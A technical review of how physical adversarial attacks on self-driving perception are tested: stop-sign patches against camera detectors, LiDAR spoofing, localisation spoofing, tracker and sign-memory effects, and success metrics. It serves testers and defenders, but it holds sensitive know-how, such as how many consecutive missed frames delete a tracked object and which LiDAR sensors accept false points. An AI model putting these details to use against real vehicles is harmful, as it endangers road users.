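At 25 mph, a car must start braking about ten metres from the line, so a detection within nine metres, where Eykholt and colleagues took some of their measurements, comes too late for the car to stop there. Unless the detector found the sign earlier and the car is already braking, finding it at nine metres only reduces how far the car overshoots. The stationary positions in the 2017 classifier study reached 12 metres, which is still too close for a car to stop in time at 30 mph. At 20 mph the car can stop in less than seven metres, so some of these measurements would matter in slow traffic.

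The stretch that matters to a tester starts where the detector normally first finds the object and ends at the last point where the vehicle can still brake in time. An attack success rate for that stretch, at a stated speed and braking rate, is more useful than an average over the whole approach.

### The 2023 stop-sign results

These distances help explain the stop-sign test by Wang and colleagues, in which none of the three patterns, labelled RP2, SIB and FTE, made the simulated car cross the line in ten runs at each speed. Two of the patterns were reproductions because their designers did not supply the code. One of these was RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

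In the table, the clean-sign column applies the study's own averaging over nine distance bands to its detection rates for an unaltered sign.

| Detector and pattern | Frames missed, pattern on the sign | Frames missed, clean sign | Stop-line violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
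| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The car also stopped every time in the benign control. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached the last braking point. For SIB on YOLO v3, the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres, compared with 100% for a clean sign. At 30 mph, the car's camera captures about seven frames over those five metres, and the car doesn't have to brake until the end of that stretch. The chance of missing the sign in all seven frames is less than one in ten million if the misses are independent, as they are in this simulation.

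The clean-sign column matters most for the highest figure, 71.2%. YOLO v2 found no clean signs beyond 20 metres, so most of that figure comes from frames in which it would have missed the sign anyway. At 25 mph, the detector has to find the sign before the car is 10 metres away. Between 15 and 10 metres, the pattern had no visible effect, as YOLO v2 found the altered sign in 76.2% of frames and the clean one in 71.3%.

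FTE delayed YOLO v5's detection of the sign. It cut the share of frames in which the detector found the sign from 52.3% to 3.9% between 35 and 30 metres, and from 89.4% to 48.4% between 30 and 25 metres. Between 25 and 20 metres, however, the detector found the altered sign in 88.2% of frames, just early enough for a hard stop from 35 mph.

A car that brakes at only 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop from that speed. The longer distance explains why this pairing did cause violations at the gentler braking rate. YOLO v5 never detected the altered sign beyond 35 metres, so by the formula every run at 3.4 m/s² should have crossed the line, but at most half did. The simulated car may sometimes have braked harder than its nominal rate, so testers should log the deceleration the car actually reaches.

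Some of the zeros are less reliable than others. YOLO v2 cannot detect a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the car needs 20 metres to stop at 35 mph, so it should have struggled to stop even without an attack. Wang and colleagues later compare only settings where the car always stopped for a clean sign, and they give no results for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph or for YOLO v3 at 35 mph. These omissions are hard to reconcile with their benign control, in which the car always stopped at all three speeds. The results for YOLO v5 do not have this problem.

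Faster R-CNN missed the altered sign only between 40 and 45 metres, in about 47% of frames. Wang and colleagues used sign images from the researchers who had designed the pattern, but their copy of the detector may have differed from the original, so the 5.2% may reflect poor transfer between two versions of the same model.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the outdoor test from 2018, their copy of the sticker attack hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%. The rate was much lower when they filmed from the driving lane, following the path of a real car, with the sign at the roadside. The attack then hid the sign in 41.8% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. Differences in the camera and the light may account for part of the drop.

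These results are for patterns designed without considering braking distance. A redesigned version by the same researchers made the car run the stop line, so the zeros do not show that motion protects a car from every printed pattern.

### Spoofing a LiDAR sensor at driving speed

A printed pattern has to keep working through every change in its image. LiDAR spoofing alters the distance measurements themselves, so it does not depend on how large an object appears. However, the attacker has to keep affecting a moving sensor, and until recently this limited experiments to low speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, lists earlier tests, and in none of them did a vehicle approach the attacker at more than 5 km/h.

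Sato and colleagues raised the speed to 60 km/h (37 mph) and the range to 110 metres. On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian who stood two metres beside the lane. The researchers tried to hide the pedestrian from detection. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured detection over the last 70 metres.

The next table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with two commercial sensors. The Hesai AT128 has a feature that helps it reject laser pulses from other devices. The no-attack columns come from the study's benign detection rates.

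| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

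With the Livox sensor, the software missed the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 23 metres away, the distance it needs to stop from 60 km/h when braking at 6 m/s². The miss rate between 20 and 30 metres varied little with speed. It was 97% at 10 km/h, 96% at 60 km/h, and 99% or 100% at speeds in between.

The Hesai results are harder to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at short range even without the attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, the miss rate under attack was 50%, no higher than the ordinary rate. At 40 to 50 metres, it was 100% with the attack and 30% without. Whether the attack would lead to a collision depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. A car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 41 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking where the attack works well. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can wait until it is 23 metres away, where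 the attack made no measurable difference.

In these runs, the detection software did not control the car. For a closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues used a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under a hiding attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. A vehicle can stop from that speed in well under a metre, so the software must have missed the obstacle almost until contact. In an appearing attack at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

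The experiments therefore show missed detections at 60 km/h, but wrong driving only at 5 and 15 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that missed detections at 60 km/h would also cause wrong driving, and the Livox figures support this. They could not test it because of the limits of their site. The road was also flat and straight, and their equipment followed the car only horizontally, so the results may not extend to hilly roads. The same group's later paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), extends the work to detecting such attacks.

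#### Errors in the vehicle's own position

Spoofing can also disrupt localisation, which is how a vehicle works out where it is. Many systems do this by matching each LiDAR sweep to a stored map or to earlier sweeps. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested three popular matching programs on a moving ground vehicle and produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three. These errors are wider than a typical lane, and a drift of less than a metre can take a car onto the lane marking.

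The 4.2 metres is an error in the estimated position, and a car would not necessarily steer that far off course. In the threat model, the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, without satellite navigation or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Few full-size autonomous cars are likely to depend so heavily on one sensor.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier spoofing of localisation worked mainly in open places with few distinct features, where the software has little else to match. The paper's newer attack also succeeded in cities and indoors, but a check that compared the LiDAR-based position with the vehicle's inertial measurements detected the resulting errors with more than 90% accuracy. Motion helps the defender here because the inertial sensors measure it without using the laser returns that the attacker can alter.

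## Tracking, sign memory and planning after a wrong detection

A detector that misses a stop sign in one frame has often detected it in earlier frames, and the rest of the driving software may still have a record of the sign. Whether the car stops depends on how long the software keeps that record and how the planner uses it.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

In every frame, the most common type of tracker predicts where each object on its list should appear, usually with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. It then matches new detections to these predictions, typically by how much the boxes overlap, and uses each match to correct the object's estimated position and speed. If an object has no match, the tracker keeps the predicted position and counts one missed frame.

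*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses *H* and *R* for the two thresholds that control a tracker's list of objects. The tracker adds an object once the detector has found it in *H* frames in a row, and deletes it after *R* frames without a match. The paper's main settings come from an earlier tracking study, which recommended 0.2 seconds' worth of frames for *H* and two seconds' worth for *R*. At 30 frames per second, *H* is 6 and *R* is 60.

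A car at 30 mph covers 27 metres in two seconds, and an attack would have to hide a listed stop sign continuously over that distance to remove it. The car needs 15 metres to stop when it brakes hard, so the attack would have to start hiding the sign at least 42 metres from the line. After the deletion, the attack would also have to keep the detector from finding the sign in six frames in a row, during which the car travels less than three metres.

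### Where the 98% figure comes from

Jia and colleagues concluded that a hiding attack must succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect tracking, and that no attack published by then came close. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it. If the detector finds the object once in 60 frames, the tracker restarts its count of missed frames and keeps the object, so an attack that succeeds in the other 59 frames (98.3%) can still fail.

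The calculation applies to a tracker that waits 60 frames before deleting an object. Jia and colleagues also tested a setting of five frames, because deployed systems usually use lower thresholds. The next table gives the chance that a stretch of frames just long enough to delete an object contains no detection, assuming that detection in each frame is independent.

| Tracker deletes an object after | Attack hides it in 90% of frames | Attack hides it in 98% of frames |
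| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 missed frames | 59% | 90% |
| 6 missed frames | 53% | 89% |
| 40 missed frames | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60 missed frames | 0.2% | 30% |

An approach contains many such stretches, so a deletion is more likely over the whole approach than in any single stretch. Even so, an attack with a 90% success rate would probably defeat a five-frame tracker but rarely a 60-frame one.

The order of the misses also matters. An attack that hides a sign in 60 consecutive frames out of 120 has a success rate of only 50%, but it makes the tracker delete the sign from its list. Fewer misses can keep a sign off the list if the tracker has not listed it yet. If *H* is 6, a miss rate of 17% is enough, as long as the misses fall on every sixth frame.

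No frame-level rate separates attacks that disturb tracking from attacks that don't. For each run, a tester can more usefully report the longest unbroken series of detections before the tracker listed the object and the longest series of misses afterwards.

Jia and colleagues measured what happens during shorter gaps. They digitally altered 20 clips of ordinary driving, targeting vehicles rather than signs, and ran them through the YOLO v3 detector and a tracker. An attack that only erased the target's detections had a success rate of up to 25% before the 60 frames were over. In these cases the car with the camera had changed direction during the gap, so the target reappeared too far from its predicted position for the tracker to match the two. The car's own motion can therefore break a track well before the tracker would delete it.

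An attack counted as successful if the tracker no longer matched the target to any existing track when the attack ended. The test was open-loop, so it does not show whether a car would have braked or steered differently.

### Errors that a tracker passes on

A tracker that tolerates missing detections may still accept wrong ones. When the detector reports an object slightly out of place, the tracker uses that position to update its estimate of the object's speed, and the tracked position can drift away from the real object. In the same 20 clips, Jia and colleagues found that displacing detections in two or three consecutive frames was enough, on average, for an attack to succeed. With three frames, nearly all the attacks succeeded.

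The false track can last for up to two seconds with the 60-frame setting, while the real object stays off the list for 0.2 seconds after the detector finds it again. Jia and colleagues warn that this could lead to emergency braking or a crash. At 30 mph a car travels less than three metres in 0.2 seconds, so that delay would matter mainly if the car ahead were already close. A false vehicle in the lane for two seconds seems more serious.

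A wrong label can also break a track. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track after half a second. The new track was then too short for the prediction module to use. This was a single demonstration with labels changed in software, and the result depends on how the tracker handles object types. It still shows why a tester should log each object's label and track number as well as missed frames.

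Persistent detection errors also degrade tracking more generally. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) paired two detectors with four common trackers in the CARLA simulator and altered the camera images to produce large numbers of false detections. They ran 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. One of their measures, HOTA, combines how well a system detects objects with how consistently it follows them. With YOLO v3 as the detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, depending on the tracker. With YOLO v4, it fell to 25–27%.

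Another measure is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false detections and identity mix-ups) to real objects. In the worst case it fell to −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. In the first frames of the attack, however, false detections were rare and the trackers were largely unaffected.

These results assume an attacker who can alter the whole camera image, so they provide little evidence about whether the attack could be carried out physically. They also measure only the tracker's output, not how the car responds. When Wu, Chan and colleagues used one fixed alteration for all frames, most of the false objects were labelled "birds" or "chairs", which driving software that tracks mainly vehicles would often filter out. A very poor tracking score could therefore overstate the effect on the car.

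A sudden gap in a track can help the defender. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks an image with several randomly varied copies of a detector. To save computing time, one version runs these checks only after a tracked object has disappeared for three consecutive frames. In an outdoor test against this version, a patch on a stop sign succeeded in 5.8% of frames. Starting the checks after a single missed frame cut the success rate to 3.3%, but the detector's ordinary misses then triggered them almost constantly. Waiting for five missed frames raised the success rate to 7.9%. This version needs an existing track, so the checks may never start if the patch already works when the sign first comes into view.

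### Sign memory in production cars

A tracker's record of an unseen object lasts a few seconds at most. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some production cars remember traffic signs for much longer. They kept each of four cars stationary, displayed an ordinary sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been.

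Wang, Xie and colleagues used the driver's display to tell whether the car had remembered the sign. A remembered speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, while a remembered stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed. They repeated each combination of sign display time and waiting time three times.

Three of the four cars remembered signs, even after a one-second display and a one-minute wait. One of them, which the study calls C2, remembered both stop signs and speed limits. C3 and C4, which recognise only speed limits, remembered those. C1, which recognises only stop signs, never remembered one.

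This memory lasts until the car reaches a particular place, whereas a tracker's record expires after a time. The speed limit appeared when the car reached the spot where the sign had stood, so the car must have kept some record of that location. The record can't have come from a stored map, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a parking structure.

The experiment does not show how quickly a moving car registers a sign, because the cars were stationary while the sign was visible. The shortest time tested was one second, and a car might need only a few frames.

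Sign memory also can't fully explain why most published attacks failed on these cars. C1 had no sign memory, yet none of the stop-sign attacks worked on it. The only two successes were against C2, which remembers stop signs. Poor black-box transfer is a more likely explanation for the failures on C1.

### Measuring attacks on a car that remembers signs

Averaging an attack's success over all frames is misleading for such a car, since one detection at the right moment can settle the outcome. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore derived two measures from success rates at different distances, called SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They use these quantities:

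- *d* is the distance at which the detector normally begins to find the sign.
- *n* is the number of equal segments into which the tester divides that distance.
- *f*ᵢ is the attack's frame-level success rate in segment *i*.
- *v* is the car's speed.
- *t* is the shortest time in which the car can register and remember a sign.

During the time *t* the car travels a distance of *vt*, which the study calls a memory segment. The approach contains *d* ÷ *vt* memory segments, so each of the tester's *n* segments contains *d* ÷ *nvt* of them. A hiding attack has to succeed in every memory segment. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of this is the product of the individual chances:

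SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d* ÷ *nvt*)

An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one memory segment. Its chance of success is 1 minus the chance that it fails in all of them:

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d* ÷ *nvt*)

Suppose the approach has five memory segments, the tester measures the same five, and an attack succeeds half the time in each. A frame average would be 50% for either type of attack, but SysHA would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and SysAA would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

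This difference can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one published pair, both called SIB, the hiding attack's frame average was about three times the appearing attack's when the attacker knew the model. But the hiding attack's SysHA was only 45.1%, while the appearing attack's SysAA was 87.6%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same pair on six other models, SysHA was 12.4% and SysAA was 64.2%. In another comparison, a design change raised an appearing attack's frame average by 22 percentage points but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at least once on almost every approach.

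#### A worked case

Wang, Xie and colleagues give real data for the calculation in their rates for the sticker attack RP2 against YOLO v2. These equal the rates that Wang, Luo and colleagues measured on video in 2023, so the clean-sign rates from that study can serve as a benign control.

| Distance to the sign | Frames missed, RP2 on the sign | Frames missed, clean sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
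| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

The frame average for RP2 is 56.8%. Its SysHA at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, is about 10% if the car needs one second to register a sign. A memory segment is then 11.2 metres long, so the exponent is 30 ÷ (6 × 11.2), or about 0.45. The product of the six success rates is 0.0065, and raising it to the power of 0.45 gives the SysHA.

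The result depends heavily on speed and on *t*, the time the car needs to register a sign. At 35 mph the result rises to 20%, because the car passes through fewer memory segments. At 25 mph it falls to about 1% if the car needs only half a second to register a sign. Since nobody has measured *t* on a moving production car, Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over three speeds and 20 values of *t* between 0.05 and 1 second, and got 6.6%.

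Applying the formula directly to the same 60 combinations gives about 5%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the study's rule that a memory segment overlapping several measured segments gets their average success rate.

One clear advantage of SysHA in this example is that the last two rows, where YOLO v2 misses clean signs as well, hardly affect it, because multiplying by a number close to 1 changes the result very little. Leaving those rows out lowers the frame average from 56.8% to about 35%.

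The measure covers the whole approach up to the sign, which suits a test of what the driver's display shows better than a test of braking. At 25 mph, a detection in the last ten metres comes too late for the car to stop at the line, so the rates in the first two rows shouldn't count in a braking test. For the stretch from 30 to 10 metres, the same calculation gives 43% instead of 10%.

The higher figure of 43% comes from the detector's ordinary misses, so it doesn't show that RP2 is more dangerous. The formula gives 48% for the same stretch with the clean sign's miss rates.

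#### Whether the segments are independent

Both formulas assume that success in one memory segment is independent of success in the next. In practice, a badly printed patch or glare on the sign may affect the whole approach. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success in each segment on half of all runs, and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate in each of five segments is 50%, but it hides the sign throughout 30% of runs, not the 3% given by the formula. An appearing attack with the same pattern succeeds in 70% of runs, not 97%.

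If all five segments always succeed or fail together, both types of attack succeed in half of all runs. Such correlation raises the success rate of hiding attacks and lowers that of appearing attacks. SysHA can therefore be too low, which is more worrying for a safety assessment than being too high.

Correlation between segments could have a large effect for RP2. If a car travelling at 25 mph needs 0.45 seconds to register a sign, each memory segment is five metres long and matches one row of the table. If the outcomes in each segment are independent, the attack hides the sign over the whole approach in 0.65% of runs. With the strongest possible correlation, it would do so in 10%, because it cannot hide the sign over the whole approach more often than it does in its weakest segment.

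The formula also treats all frames in a memory segment as a single event. With *t* at one second and 20 frames per second, it uses the miss rate for a single frame as the chance of hiding the sign for 20 frames in a row. This is reasonable if the misses come in long runs, but it greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success if the misses are scattered and the car needs only a few detections to register the sign.

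A tester with recordings of complete runs can avoid these assumptions by calculating the share of runs in which the sign stayed hidden in every segment and comparing it with SysHA. Published averages for each distance can't be used for this check because they don't show which misses occurred in the same run.

Neither formula covers misclassification attacks, such as one that changes the number on a speed-limit sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the remembered one. If it does, the segment closest to the sign determines which limit the car displays; otherwise, the most distant segment does. They left this for further study, so a tester would have to find out whether the car replaces remembered readings before choosing a measure.

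### From a wrong detection to a wrong plan

An error that outlasts the tracker or the car's memory must still change the plan to affect how the car drives. Zhang and colleagues trace this in their survey with a graph for each kind of attack. The graph's nodes represent the attack, the software errors it causes and the physical consequence. The arrows between them are labelled with conditions, and an error leads to that consequence only if it meets all the conditions along one path.

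A patch on a stop sign can keep the camera from detecting the sign, which can cause a planning error and then a rule violation. The camera must miss the sign reliably in every frame, a property that the survey calls high continuity. The missed detection leads to a planning error only if the map has no data for the sign and the sign matters in the current traffic situation.

Attacks that succeed in less than 90% of frames count as having medium continuity. This limit is only a rough guide, because an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would often get past a five-frame tracker but almost never past a 60-frame one.

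The survey also has a rule that tracking can raise continuity from medium to high. That makes sense for an appearing attack, since the tracker fills the gaps between false detections. But it weakens a hiding attack by filling the gaps with the real object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in their findings, where they name persistence as a requirement for attacks that remove objects. Persistence is also difficult for attacks on predicted movements. In one earlier study, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

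The survey's requirement that an error occur close to the car is hard to meet because the sensors record nearby objects in more detail. Prediction can allow a more distant error to affect the car. If the tracker lists a false vehicle farther away and the prediction module forecasts that it will cross the car's path, the planner may brake before any conflict occurs. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack more feasible than placing a false object directly in front of the car, but they inferred this from the graph rather than from driving tests.

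Some errors matter only in particular situations. A spoofed obstacle straight ahead clearly calls for a stop, but the effect of a late detection depends on the vehicles' relative speeds. A tester who reports a collision should therefore also report how narrow a range of speeds and positions produces it. Most sign attacks use stop signs, where the danger is easy to see, and there is much less evidence on other signs.

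#### Tolerance in Apollo

Many researchers connect a detector, a tracker and a prediction model and treat the result as a driving system. Zhang and colleagues compared these test set-ups with Baidu's Apollo software and found that Apollo has several safeguards they lack. Apollo smooths the tracked path of an object before predicting its movement. It uses the neural prediction model, which earlier attacks targeted, only if the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the prediction relies mainly on the lanes.

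Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. One published attack made a parked car appear to move, so that the prediction model predicted it would pull out. Zhang and colleagues concluded from Apollo's design that it would not have predicted any movement for the parked car, so the error would have gone no further. Other versions or configurations might behave differently.

The graphs rest on expert judgement. Two specialists drew each graph separately and resolved any disagreements. In a pilot study, 15 researchers each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. Because the graphs contain no probabilities, a tester can use them to list conditions to check but not to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

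#### When the car decides to stop

A planner's rule for accepting a detection can matter as much as the tracker. In the simulator test by Wu, Guo and colleagues, the car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Requiring three frames protects the car from brief false detections, but a hiding attack can still succeed if the detector finds the sign in one or two frames.

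Without a patch, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch and no defence, its performance worsened quickly as speed increased. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed more than half of its stops under one of the lighting adjustments tested. This patch was the type redesigned to account for braking distance, so the result doesn't contradict the 2023 study, which found no violations with older patterns.

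The outdoor part of the same study suggests a less serious outcome. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the sign. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% closer than 4 metres. At 40 km/h, a camera taking 20 frames per second captures about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres. A car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed needs about ten metres to stop, so three detections among those 14 frames would have started the stop with just enough room left. The simulated patch must have worked from further away, or the simulated detector found the sign later.

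To test the effect of an overloaded computer, Wu, Guo and colleagues also ran the detector at lower frame rates while the controls continued to update 20 times per second. For the undefended car, approach speed affected the number of missed stops much more than frame rate did. Frame rate had a larger effect on the defence that waits for a tracked sign to disappear. At 40 km/h, the defended car missed more stops when the detector ran only 5 to 10 times per second, because the tracker had too few frames to establish the sign before the patch took effect.

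## Sensor noise, signal processing and combined sensors

The tracker and planner can only use what the detector finds. Light from a patched sign passes through a lens onto a sensor chip, and an image processor turns the chip's output into the image the detector receives. Each step can remove part of the patch's pattern. To measure how much one step weakens the attack, a tester changes only that step and compares the attack's frame-level success rates.

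### From the sign to the model's input

| Step | What can weaken the attack | How to measure the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing | Printers cannot reproduce every screen colour, and they smear fine detail | Compare the digital pattern with a close, well-lit photograph of the print |
| Lens | Imperfect focus and dirt blur small shapes | Photograph a chart of ever finer lines and measure how much contrast remains |
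| Exposure | Areas that are too bright or too dark lose all detail | Count the pixels on the sign that are pure white or pure black |
| Motion | The image smears while the shutter is open | Compare frames from a moving and a parked car at the same distance |
| Random noise | Each pixel's brightness varies from frame to frame | Record many frames of a still scene |
| Image processing | Noise reduction, sharpening and colour correction alter the pattern | Process one raw recording with different settings |
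| Compression and resizing | Software discards fine detail | Run the detector on copies with and without each step |

Each comparison also needs a clean sign as a benign control.

Resizing is easy to overlook. The stop sign that appeared 76 pixels wide at 20 metres in the earlier example is 25 pixels wide if the software shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels for the model. A test on full-size photographs would give the pattern three times as much detail in each direction as the model would receive on the road.

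Motion blur depends on how far the sign's image moves during the exposure. If the same example camera takes a hundredth-of-a-second exposure from a car driving straight at 30 mph, a sign three metres to the side smears by about two pixels at 20 metres and eight at 10 metres. Driving straight therefore blurs a pattern only slightly while the car still has room to brake. Turning matters more, because turning at 20° per second smears the image by about seven pixels at any distance.

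Image processing is the hardest step to reproduce. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes how a camera's processor converts raw sensor measurements into a finished image through a series of modules, whose workings manufacturers usually keep secret. A phone camera may process the same pattern quite differently from a car's camera.

According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), earlier physical attacks assumed that the lens, sensor and processor leave the attack pattern intact. The paper demonstrates attacks that exploit slight differences in how cameras process images to target particular camera types. A tester should therefore use the vehicle's own camera where possible, since another camera could make the attack look weaker or stronger.

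### Noise and contrast in low light

In low light, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, or amplify a weak signal, which amplifies its noise as well. The usual noise model has two parts:

σ² = *ax* + *b*

Here *x* is a pixel's average signal and σ² is the variance, which measures how much the signal fluctuates around that average. The signal-dependent part, *ax*, arises because light reaches the pixel as separate photons, whose number varies randomly. The constant part, *b*, comes mainly from the electronics that read out the pixel. To measure *a* and *b*, a tester photographs an evenly lit grey surface many times at several brightness levels and plots the variance against the average. The slope of the line is *a*, and its value at zero brightness is *b*.

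When the signal is measured in electrons, *a* is 1. Suppose that *b* is 25 and that, in daylight, a light area of the pattern gives 6,000 electrons per pixel and a dark area gives 4,000. The difference is 2,000 electrons and its noise is the square root of 6,025 + 4,025, or about 100, so the contrast is about 20 times the noise.

With a hundredth of the light, the two areas give 60 and 40 electrons. The light area is still 50% brighter, but the difference is now 20 electrons, only 1.6 times the noise of about 12. If we compare one pixel from each area, the dark one will measure brighter about 5% of the time.

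Large shapes in an attack pattern remain detectable through sensor noise better than fine detail does. Noise reduction works roughly like averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging 16 pixels raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.6 to 6.5, but it removes any detail smaller than the averaged area. The noise also changes with every frame, so a pattern that is barely strong enough to work may succeed in one frame and fail in the next.

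Noise can change a driving model's output without any attack. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written reason for it. The study used 1,996 recorded scenes and added random noise with standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The average distance between the planned path and the one driven was 2.00 metres without added noise, 2.01 at the lowest noise level and 2.30 at the highest.

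The path changed by more than these averages in some scenes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that noise moved the planned path by more than 5 metres in 18.8% of scenes at the lowest noise level, which they describe as typical sensor noise, and in 70.6% at the highest. The 5 metres combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path and corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. An attack test that counted such a shift as a success would therefore have a success rate of almost 19% from typical noise alone.

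The added noise was equally strong in bright and dark areas, so the study covers only the constant part of the noise model. The test was also open-loop, and a car that replans several times a second might correct many of these shifts.

### LiDAR points and the 2019 replay test

A LiDAR sensor calculates the distance *d* to an object from the time *t* between sending a laser pulse and receiving its reflection:

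*d* = *ct* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond, or a billionth of a second, changes the distance by 15 centimetres.

The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance. The Velodyne VLP-16, an older sensor that many attack studies use, has 16 laser lines spaced 2° apart. If it takes a measurement every 0.2° horizontally, it records about 200 points on the back of a car at 10 metres but only about 13 at 40 metres. An attacker therefore has to add many points to create a convincing false car close to the ego vehicle, but has few points to remove to hide a real car far away.

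In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested whether false points alone would make Apollo detect an obstacle about five metres ahead. They spoofed a VLP-16 LiDAR indoors and could add about 100 points across 8° of its view, around 60 of them reliably. They then merged false points with LiDAR data that Apollo's developers had recorded on roads in California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the merged data.

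The researchers first replayed spoofing signals recorded in an earlier study and in their own experiments. Next, they placed their recorded points at 100 angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each, four to six metres from the car. Apollo detected no false obstacle in any of these tests.

Size was probably part of the reason, since the back of a real car five metres away spans about 20° and returns many more points. Apollo also filters the data in several stages. It discards points outside the road, divides the remaining area into a grid and uses a model to estimate how likely each cell is to contain part of an obstacle. It then groups the cells that score above a threshold and drops groups with a low average score. A tester can find where an attack fails by counting the false points or cells that remain after each stage.

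Attacks designed around the detector overcame this limit. They succeeded about 75% of the time in the same paper, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reported a success rate of about 80% across three detectors.

The replay's zero success rate also depended on the software version and the equipment. Cao and colleagues used Apollo 2.5. Sun and colleagues replayed signals with equipment that could add up to 200 points, and the replay was effective on Apollo 5.0 but still ineffective on two other detectors.

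### How newer LiDAR designs changed the results

Many newer LiDAR sensors have features that keep them from mistaking another LiDAR's pulses for their own. Timing randomisation makes the sensor fire at times an outsider can't predict. Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's pulses a recognisable form, and the sensor rejects returns that don't match it.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine LiDAR models and measured how many false points an attack could add to seven of them. The last column gives the success rate within the part of the view that the attack reached.

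| Sensor | Protection | False points | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 43.8% |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | 0.1% |
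| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

The OS1-32 and the Horizon have the same type of protection but gave very different results, so a feature on a data sheet is weak evidence of how well a sensor resists spoofing. The strength of the randomisation matters, because varying the firing time by 100 nanoseconds scatters false points over 15 metres, while varying it by one nanosecond moves them by only 15 centimetres. The L515 is also a poor guide to cars because its range is only nine metres.

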